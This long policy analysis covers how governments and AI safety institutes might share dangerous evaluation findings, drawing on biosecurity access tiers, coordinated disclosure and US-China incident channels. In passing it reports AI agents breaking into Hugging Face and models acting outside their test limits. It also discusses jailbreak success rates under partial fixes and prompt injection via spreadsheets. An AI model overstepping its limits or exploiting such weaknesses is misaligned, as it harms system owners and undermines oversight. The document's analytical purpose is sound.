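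An independent custodian like IBBIS would fill a gap in the Canadian advice to AI safety institutes, which would let vetted recipients have dangerous test data but creates no body to vet them. It would also protect the exchange from domestic politics. CAISI's partners lost a source of information when the US government reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing capability reports. If CAISI had deposited its methods with such a custodian, approved foreign researchers could have kept using them, at least until the methods were out of date.

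AI findings would need to be declassified much sooner than findings about pathogens. A pathogen's danger changes slowly, but a company may replace a model within months, and a list of the old model's weaknesses is then mainly of historical interest. There would also be more to review, because safety institutes produce new transcripts and attack methods with every major model, while IBBIS's committee handles requests for material from a small number of studies. A review committee could easily fall behind and reach its decisions after the model has been retired, too late to be useful.

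The IBBIS system is civilian in spirit, but the criteria in Microsoft's account don't bar military laboratories. A defence scientist who studies screening could plausibly count as a legitimate researcher. Civilian and defence researchers also work together in industry. The 2026 follow-up had authors from DNA companies, a British university and RTX BBN Technologies, which is part of a large American defence company. Excluding everyone with a defence employer would have kept some of the people who build the screening tools out of the project.

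Tiers reduce the number of people who hold sensitive material, but they don't control what those people do with it. An approved researcher could break the agreement and send a copy to an army, and IBBIS might never know. A live pathogen from a culture collection is harder to pass on because it needs trained handling and cold storage, and somebody may notice if the sample is missing. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so there is no missing sample to notice.

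Other biologists want to extend managed access to AI data and tools. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a proposal in *Science*, would restrict a narrow set of pathogen data that could make AI models more useful for harm. Almost all other biological data would stay open, and governments would regularly reassess the restrictions. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, proposed in January 2026 that developers of biological AI tools grant access according to each tool's risk. Unlike restricting findings, restricting training data takes effect before anyone has a dangerous model to test, but it works only for data that isn't already public.

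### The American rules on risky research

The United States has recently changed how it decides which biological research is too dangerous to fund. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to replace the government's 2024 policy on dual-use research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The replacement, issued in July 2026, mainly covers gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that can make it more harmful or help it spread. They may do this to predict how a virus will evolve or to design vaccines.

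According to Cobb (2026) in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, the new policy looks at the possible consequences of research, whereas earlier rules relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens. Research is "dangerous" if it could have serious consequences for society and aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has separate rules for work abroad.

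| Type of research | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Research that could potentially become dangerous in this sense | Allowed if an independent board finds that it doesn't meet the definition |
| Research in a "country of concern", or abroad by an institution or individual of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky research in countries with inadequate oversight | Allowed only after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's oversight |

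Scientists must state in writing whether a project falls into the first two categories, and their institution must confirm it. If an experiment unexpectedly produces a dangerous result, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who don't can lose federal research money for up to five years. Agencies have 180 days, until mid-January 2027, to issue detailed guidance. An earlier suspension of funding for potentially dangerous work continues until the agencies issue that guidance and the review board exists.

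None of this depends on whether research is civil or military. Defence research could even move faster, since officials can request a quicker review for work that is critical to national security if its benefits exceed its risks. The policy also exempts medical products that protect against biological weapons.

A rule based on a finding's consequences suits AI better than a list of restricted findings. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists can't keep up when people can design new organisms relatively easily. AI has never had anything as stable as a list of pathogens, and a list of sensitive jailbreaks would be out of date before officials agreed on it. But judging consequences takes more expertise and leaves more room for disagreement. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that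 even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording of the U.S. policy on pathogen research will make the rules less clear.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports a different objection from the American Society for Microbiology, which says the policy defines several categories so broadly that ending the research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer would rather see money go into safer laboratories and training.

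That objection would be stronger for AI evaluations. A gain-of-function experiment can create a new virus, so stopping the experiment prevents the danger. When a safety institute tests whether a model can attack a network, a company has already built the model. If the institute stopped the test, the model would still have the ability, and the public would know less about it. AI testing is closer to gain-of-function research when testers train a model to do something dangerous to see how far it could go, because they then create a new hazard.

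The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research treats purely computational research differently from laboratory work. Scientists may use federal money to develop software that designs new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. The full rules apply once they plan to make the agent. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) presents this as an alternative to banning funds for research that uses AI.

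Where research consists only of information, the policy mainly restricts who the partner can be. Nearly all AI safety research is of this kind, which makes the rule the closest American precedent for limiting its exchange. Publishing is an easy way around the rule. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from ASPR, the government's public health emergency agency, says the policy "is not intended to impede" researchers' ability to publish. A scientist in a country of concern who can't join an American-funded modelling project can still read its open papers.

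The government can also intervene when someone orders DNA. A policy of 5 November 2026 requires anyone who spends federal life-science money on synthetic DNA to buy from certified suppliers, who must check both the order and the customer. NIST will set the standards and attack the screening systems to find weaknesses. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy takes full effect in October 2027. It also applies to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. They will have to block any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

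The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, and NTI wants Congress to pass a law that covers every supplier. The same gap would be much larger in AI because companies pay for most work on the leading models. Conditions on public research grants would apply to universities but leave out many of the people with the most sensitive results.

Biology's controls on information also don't have to stop every leak, because a person with a stolen protein design still needs DNA, equipment and laboratory skill to make anything from it. Someone with a working cyberattack tool needs only a computer and a target. Among AI safety findings, those about biological weapons therefore benefit most from biology's existing safeguards, and an institute that shares cyber results has to rely much more on choosing the right recipient.

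## What does cyber security show about sharing weaknesses and warnings?

The researchers who found the gap in DNA screening kept it confidential until suppliers had a patch. They took this practice, called coordinated disclosure, from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to whoever can fix it, and publishes the details only when a fix is ready or an agreed period has ended.

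Suppose a university researcher discovers that a malformed file lets an attacker take over a popular email program. She sends the company that makes the program a description of the flaw, usually with a short piece of code that proves it is real. The company reproduces the problem, works out which versions have it and writes a fix. The two sides then agree on a date for the company to release the fix with a public notice. On that day, the flaw also gets a number in a public catalogue so everyone can refer to it, and the researcher can publish her account. If the company ignores her, or if many companies' products have the same flaw, she can ask a coordinating body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University to contact them.

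Deadlines put pressure on companies that are slow to fix security flaws. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a company 90 days to release a fix. If the company meets the deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users have time to install the fix.

Until they do, the report helps attackers as much as defenders, because both need to know what triggers the flaw. Releasing a repair can also increase the danger for a while, since an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. In March 2017 Microsoft repaired a flaw in Windows. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a tool for exploiting it that, by most accounts, came from the NSA. In May, two months after Microsoft released the repair, criminal software called WannaCry used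 the flaw to lock computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

Coordinated disclosure chooses recipients by whether they can repair the flaw, not by whether they are civil or military. A defence ministry that writes its own software receives reports about flaws in it, as a company would, while an army that only uses an email program learns of a flaw in it when everyone else does. Excluding militaries would therefore change little while only the people repairing the flaw know about it, but would matter more when a warning has to reach users too.

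### Labels for warnings

Security teams often mark warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how widely recipients may share the information. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains the current version.

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals the sender gives it to |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
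| Amber | People in the recipient's organisation, or among its clients, who need it |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public |
| Clear | Anyone |

A sender can send several warnings about one finding. A safety institute that finds a new jailbreak could send the developer the working prompt marked Red, give other institutes a list of affected models marked Amber+Strict, and publish advice for users marked Clear.

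The labels have no legal force of their own, so they depend on trust. They also limit only who receives the information, so a military hacking unit that properly receives a Green warning can use it to plan an attack without breaking the protocol.

"Organisation" can also be ambiguous. If a South Korean institute sent CAISI an Amber+Strict warning, the recipient's organisation might be CAISI itself, the Commerce Department or the whole US government, including the NSA. The protocol lets senders add their own limits, so the institute could write "not for defence or intelligence agencies" on the warning.

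### A control that caught defenders

Governments have also tried to control offensive tools directly. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning software that evades a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions. They were worried about companies selling surveillance tools to repressive governments.

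The 2013 controls covered the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, but not the software itself. They also covered the "technology" for developing such software, which in export law includes technical knowledge. A researcher who explains to a foreign company exactly how an attacker could break into its product passes on this kind of knowledge, so the controls as first worded could have required her to get an export licence before reporting a flaw.

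When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the controls in 2015, security companies and researchers objected strongly. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, some of them for conversations between its own employees in different countries. Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal complications. The American government abandoned its draft in 2016 and sought to renegotiate the wording with the other members.

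The drafters wanted to stop surveillance companies, but they defined the controlled knowledge by its technical content, which is the same whether someone is selling an attack or reporting a flaw. An AI agreement that excluded "offensive cyber capabilities" would have the same problem. The exclusion would cover UK AISI's network attack tests and the transcripts that institutes from several countries analysed together, even though the purpose of both was to warn people.

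### Reports that reach an intelligence service

In September 2021 China brought in a rule that requires companies to report security flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. Few flaws are fixed that quickly, so the ministry usually learns of a flaw while attackers can still use it. The rule also forbids sharing details of an unpublished flaw with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

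The ministry is a civilian body. But *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that it shares the information with China's national computer emergency team, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. Other partners had links to the Chinese military.

This evidence shows that Chinese intelligence has access to the reports, but not that it used any particular report in an attack. Microsoft added circumstantial evidence in 2022, when it said that hackers in China were using more previously unknown flaws and that the new rule was a likely reason. The hackers could also have found or bought more flaws themselves.

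An agreement that barred only military recipients might allow all of this. The first recipient regulates industry, the second handles computer emergencies, and even the Ministry of State Security isn't part of the armed forces. A government that wants to keep its findings from foreign hackers also has to restrict intelligence services and ask who might get the findings after the first recipient.

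The Chinese government presents the rule as ordinary security regulation. It requires companies to fix flaws and warn users, and it generally forbids anyone to publish a flaw before a fix exists. A government also has good reason to want early notice. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a great many programs, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. The Chinese ministry said it learned of the flaw about two weeks later, and it suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months. The engineer had reported the flaw to the right people under coordinated disclosure, but the ministry's concern was also reasonable, since Chinese networks were among those at risk.

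Like China, the EU requires manufacturers to report security flaws to public authorities. Its Cyber Resilience Act gives them 24 hours to send an early warning, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Chinese officials deny that their government hacks other countries and accuse the NSA of hoarding flaws to use against Chinese targets.

Private channels can leak as well. Through one programme, Microsoft gives security companies details of flaws shortly before it releases fixes, so that they can update their products in time. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement, after material from the programme appeared in attack code online. Microsoft could recognise its own material in the code, but a safety institute would seldom have such a clear sign if a foreign agency quietly used one of the institute's jailbreaks.

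### The American process

The US government also keeps some flaws secret. When an agency finds a flaw that the maker doesn't know about, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the maker. Under the White House's 2017 charter, a board from several departments considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how useful the flaw is to intelligence and law enforcement, and how keeping it secret could harm American companies and foreign relations. The board includes civilian departments such as Commerce and Energy as well as the Defense Department and the CIA, and the NSA provides the secretariat.

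The charter favours disclosure, and the NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed over 91% of the flaws that went through its review. That percentage doesn't measure how serious the remaining flaws were. The process also exempts some flaws, such as those that a foreign partner or a contractor provides on condition of secrecy. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy and security expert Christopher Soghoian argues that the process was meant to weigh secrecy against safety but that its scales are "tilted".

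The main difference is that the American process mostly deals with flaws that the government has found or bought, while the Chinese rule makes companies hand over the flaws they know about. AI has started to blur this difference, because companies' models can now find weaknesses that interest intelligence agencies.

### Who learned what in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement on 5 December 2026 about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they affect every program that uses it. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

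The discoveries came from a kind of dangerous-capability evaluation. The companies say they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release and to give defenders time to act. The companies are civilian, and the cryptography protects bank logins and private messages, among other things. Judged by its subject, the work was as civilian as the test on a simulated company network.

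*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that private talks had been under way since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told both the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. Of these first known recipients of the warning, CAISI is civilian, while the NSA is a Defense Department agency that both breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

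Other audiences learned less, and later.

| Audience | When | What it is known to have received |
|---|---|---|
| NSA and CAISI | In talks that began in the summer | Private reports from the companies |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | By 3 December | An account from its American partner through classified channels |
| Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company | By early December | A private briefing |
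| Operators of sensitive US networks | 2 December | Instructions on which encryption methods to remove |
| The public | 2 to 5 December | Confirmation that weaknesses exist, but not where |

The British agency confirmed the discovery the day after the NSA's warning. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, The Record, a cyber security news site). Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms. He referred questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, to the NSA. His confirmation is some evidence that the discovery is real, but he didn't say whether British experts had checked the mathematics themselves or relied on the American assessment.

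Britain's agency is part of its signals intelligence service, GCHQ. So intelligence partners on either side of the Atlantic shared a result from testing AI models, much as the renewed partnership between Britain and Canada provides for sharing sensitive findings. No public account mentions a warning sent through the network of safety institutes. Members such as Kenya and Singapore may have learned of the discovery from the news, although many of their citizens' messages probably depend on the same mathematics.

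Clark and Roussi (2026) report in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* that European cyber security officials and researchers feared having to rely on American intelligence agencies to judge the security of Europe's digital infrastructure. In October it was already unclear whether the Trump administration's unpublished framework for AI models stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

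### A warning without the weakness

The usual form of coordinated disclosure would have been hard to apply here. An email program has one maker, but countless companies, governments and volunteers build a standard encryption algorithm into their products, so telling all of them in confidence would amount to making the weakness public. The repair is also slow, because it means replacing the mathematics with post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Ninety days would not be nearly enough, since even Anthropic and OpenAI, which moved their deadlines forward by years, expect to finish in the first half of 2027.

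Even a vague warning was useful here because the repair was to switch to post-quantum methods, which rely on different mathematics. An organisation could start switching without knowing which older algorithm was weak. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that, on the day of the warning, eight companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the government's call for a faster switch.

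The warning was much less helpful on how urgently to act. The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, according to a Reuters report carried by The Korea Herald, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). On the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that recent advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true, since a weakness may be serious in the long run but hard to exploit now. But Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that the mixed messages left even experts struggling to judge the danger, while the price of bitcoin fell sharply.

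The secrecy was also incomplete. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, looked at which algorithms the NSA told operators to remove and inferred that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common type of encryption. The attack would work on ordinary computers. Soghoian lists this among several unofficial clues. In another, Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that the two main methods protecting web traffic were affected.

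Valsorda's inference could be wrong. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance doesn't describe the listed algorithms as broken, and that none had approval for national security systems anyway. Still, attackers can learn where to look from advice that is specific enough to act on. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which "increasingly dire speculation" filled an information vacuum.

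Anthropic had handled other cryptographic results more openly that week. Before publishing a theoretical attack on some of the mathematics behind post-quantum methods, it showed the work to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers, who then published an assessment that the attack didn't threaten cryptography in use. Independent experts could contradict the company, and readers could check both accounts. For the secret discovery, the public has only statements from companies and governments that had agreed among themselves what to disclose. Soghoian writes that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy.

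He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, which matters because an agency that breaks codes might prefer a weakness to remain in use. Whitehouse's description of the discovery as "new" suggests that the NSA didn't know, but outsiders can't test that. The NSA also pushed operators to move away from the older methods, which would be strange if it mainly wanted to exploit them.

### When civil research stops being civil

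The NSA did more than receive reports. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report, which Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give it a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or how widely they would apply.

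Giving an intelligence agency a first look would bring American practice closer to the Chinese rule in one respect, because the agency would learn of a weakness before most of the people who depend on the affected system. The two still differ greatly, since China's rule is a published law covering all kinds of digital products, while the American plan covers one field of research and has not been adopted. But a Chinese diplomat could reasonably ask why a foreign company should trust one arrangement and not the other.

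One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Openly civil joint research could end this way even if the partners had agreed to exclude military projects, because that agreement wouldn't stop a government from removing a civil result from the exchange once it became valuable to an intelligence agency. A partner that wants protection against this needs an explicit promise that its researchers will keep access to what they produced.

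VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the companies' work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide how such research happens and "who sees what when". Soghoian replied that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, the pause used up more than half of the lead it was meant to protect, at least in this field.

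The companies have tightened security, restricted access to the findings and increased safeguards that stop their models from helping to attack widely used cryptography. But they also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

### Weaknesses that have no complete repair

AI evaluations produce two kinds of findings, which should go to different people. A jailbreak is a weakness in a model, so the developer has to hear about it first. A score on a simulated attack measures what a model can do to other people's systems, and the owners of those systems are the ones who can respond. The December discoveries resemble the attack score. Anthropic and OpenAI could make their models refuse to help with code-breaking, but that wouldn't strengthen the encryption. Telling only a small group therefore works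 better for a jailbreak than for a new ability, because most of the people who need to prepare for the ability are outside that group.

Fixes for jailbreaks are harder to verify than fixes for ordinary software. When a company repairs ordinary software, it changes the faulty instructions and can check that the attack no longer works. A model has no single faulty line to change, so the developer usually trains it on examples of the attack or adds a filter that blocks similar requests. These measures make the attack succeed less often, but they don't prove that every rewording will fail.

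Suppose a jailbreak works in 60 attempts out of 100, and new training cuts this to 2. A single attempt will then almost certainly fail. But if each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, a program that tries 100 times has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer could therefore truthfully report that the weakness is greatly reduced even though an attacker could still rely on it.

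Coordinated disclosure depends on publication eventually becoming reasonably safe, and for many model weaknesses it never quite does. Institutes could instead agree to publish a jailbreak when its success rate falls below a set level over many attempts, or when the developer retires the model. Neither rule works well for open models, because old copies stay in use. A fixed deadline would still be useful for the less sensitive parts of a finding, such as that a weakness exists and how quickly the developer responded. Without a deadline, a developer could keep the weakness secret permanently by never finishing the repair.

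Early warning matters because even a complete repair can't undo some losses. According to Matishak and Martin, the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Switching to new encryption protects future messages but not copies already made. Similarly, a developer that repairs a model can't take back instructions the model has already given to an attacker.

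When a fix is partial or slow, the most useful warning tells people what to do without describing the attack. In December that meant switching to new encryption. If a safety institute found that an AI agent could be tricked by hidden instructions in spreadsheets, it could advise companies to stop the agent from opening spreadsheets sent by strangers. An attacker would learn something from this advice, but much less than from the hidden instructions themselves. Foreign armies that use the same agent would benefit too, and governments that share such warnings have to accept this, because they cannot warn every bank and hospital without also warning the armies.

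## Can the exclusion hold between the United States and China?

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the agenda included the risks of military AI, according to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么* ("What Exactly Did China and the US Discuss on AI?", 2026), a Chinese commentary. Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington had already begun an unofficial dialogue on AI and international security in 2019, with officials listening in. In *From Geneva*, a Brookings podcast, Hass and Edelman draw on seven years of such meetings and discuss AI-enabled cyber and biological risks as concerns that both countries share.

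In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment in almost the same words. It is probably their clearest agreement on AI, and it is entirely military. Neither government had to show the other any research or equipment to make the commitment.

The government talks then stalled until May 2026, when Donald Trump visited Xi in Beijing. A month earlier, Anthropic had released Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks, which worried American and Chinese officials. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two governments agreed after the summit to a new round of talks on AI safety. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, write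 that the leaders discussed the idea but didn't formalise it.

By then the discussion had moved away from military AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). Governments find it easier to discuss a shared enemy than each other's weapons. In July a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China was willing to carry out the leaders' consensus on AI, as Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026) reported, but he didn't describe the consensus.

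Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Afterwards Bessent said they had established an AI dialogue, and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Twelve days earlier, three American agencies, including the NSA, had accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the output of American ones, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation groundless, and the talks went ahead.

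Trump and Xi sent mixed signals on AI at their summit in Washington later that week. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump wrote on the morning of 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Hours later, Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain under human control. In China's account of the talks, Xi also said the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). The leaders finished without a formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on 25 September.

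The next day both governments issued statements. They had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Separately, they had agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

### Does the incident channel cover military incidents?

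China's text on AI, as quoted by Huxiu, has only three sentences. Under it, the two sides will establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next session in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. It contains neither the word "military" nor the word "civil". Unlike the UN resolution that created the Scientific Panel, the text has no explicit military exclusion, and on an ordinary reading an army's AI accident would count as an AI incident.

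The arrangements around the text suggest that it covers only civil AI. Bessent leads the American side from the Treasury, and China's commerce ministry described the September session as part of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. The militaries have their own memorandum. A general who wanted to warn a counterpart about a malfunctioning drone would probably do so under that memorandum, although the one-page Chinese statement gave few details about it.

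According to Huxiu, American press reports add that governments would use the channel only for incidents that might seriously threaten national security, such as a runaway AI system causing damage, an attack on critical infrastructure, or an incident involving nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. This threshold is based on severity, so it would cover a serious military accident but not a minor civilian one. The published text doesn't specify who decides whether an incident is serious enough. Huxiu argues that China fears that if one side writes the definition, that side could demand explanations whenever it liked.

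Some incidents that start at civilian companies would affect the military. Suppose that AI agents like OpenAI's, which broke into Hugging Face in July, got into a Chinese military network. The cause would be civilian, so the warning would belong on the AI channel. But the people who needed it most would be Chinese officers trying to decide whether the intrusion was an American attack. A message from the US Treasury to China's commerce ministry would help only if the ministry passed it to the army at once. A rule against sharing the channel's contents with the military would prevent that.

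Both countries have had incidents of this kind. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI that acted outside the intended limits of their tests in 2026. Companies have also relied on the other country's technology to respond. According to Roytburg, Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that safeguards had stopped closed American models from helping his staff fight off the July attack, so the staff used an open Chinese model instead.

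Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system doesn't require the two governments to trust each other first, as long as they acknowledge shared vulnerabilities. He wants the system to have named contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures, so that each side could establish the facts and the other's intentions early in a crisis.

Earlier direct lines have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. China had also cancelled several military talks the previous August, in protest at a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives.

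This history gives a practical reason for a separate channel on civil AI, which might stay open when a government closes the military ones. Separation offers only modest protection, though, because China also suspended talks on climate change and illegal drugs in the same protest.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

An American intelligence error in the spring of 2026 would have been a difficult case for any such channel. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described it for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. During the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the report more closely and discovered that a chatbot had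 misidentified the cargo.

An analyst in a special operations command had used the chatbot to assess information from the ship's manifest, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). The system combined public information with classified signals intelligence and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which may have made them look more reliable than they were. One of CNN's four sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they weren't aware of the matter, according to Huxiu.

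CNN published its story two days before Bessent and He met in New York. Huxiu's commentator notes the timing and hints at a connection, but acknowledges that neither government has linked the channel to the ship. The two countries had been discussing AI talks since May, so the timing may be a coincidence.

The incident channel might not have helped in this case. Until the last moment, the officers planning the operation didn't know that AI had produced the report, so they had no AI incident to announce. China would have learned of the operation when armed Americans approached the ship, and would then have needed a military communication line. After the operation was called off, the United States had little reason to explain itself, since doing so would have revealed that it was using signals intelligence to investigate the ship.

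The error is also hard to fit into common definitions of an AI incident. GCSP's article suggests a definition that includes stolen model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failed biological safeguards, significant loss of control and behaviour outside intended limits. The last category could just about cover a misread manifest, but chatbots make factual mistakes every day, and this one mattered only because an analyst passed it to people with weapons.

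The public accounts don't identify the chatbot or establish whether it was a commercial product. If it was, a civilian study of how often the model invents facts could have helped the US military avoid the mistake, and China would have benefited as much as the United States. RAND's warning that safer systems encourage armies to use AI more boldly applies less here, because the analyst was already using an unreliable chatbot. The Pentagon also wasn't waiting for proof of reliability. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which reprints part of CNN's story, mentions a January strategy in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to speed up the military's adoption of AI.

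### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also confirmed that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents.

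Testing is more sensitive than incident reporting, since Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations as riskier than protocols on all four risks they consider. But both countries have testing practices to compare. According to GCSP's article, Trump ordered agencies in June to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, and Shanghai AI Lab, working with the organisation Concordia, requires tests for extreme risks before a model's release.

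The American scheme concentrates on cyber security, and its testing framework was still unpublished in October. In a detailed exchange, American officials would have to tell China things they hadn't told their own public. They could instead share only general advice, such as how long testers need with a model or how to record a failed attempt, which would be safer but less useful.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He referred to AI as "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it. He described the agreement in three ways, which have different consequences for a drone that chooses its own target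 during an operation ordered by a general.

| Bessent's wording | Could the drone choose its own target? |
|---|---|
| "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | No, because the choice of a target is a military decision |
| SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Yes, unless a single strike counts as a major action |
| "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Yes, because the general launched the operation |

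All three versions would have allowed the US military to board the Chinese ship. An analyst chose to use the chatbot, officers acted on the report, and the boarding party was human. Requiring a person to take part in a decision doesn't ensure that they check the machine's output, or even know that a machine produced it.

The Chinese wording was broader. *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language report on the meeting by the state news agency Xinhua, says Xi called for the two countries to increase contacts and coordination, prevent risks from AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. His sentence could include military AI but doesn't mention military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for a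 relationship of "strategic stability". Diplomats often use that phrase for nuclear weapons, but Xi applied it to the relationship as a whole.

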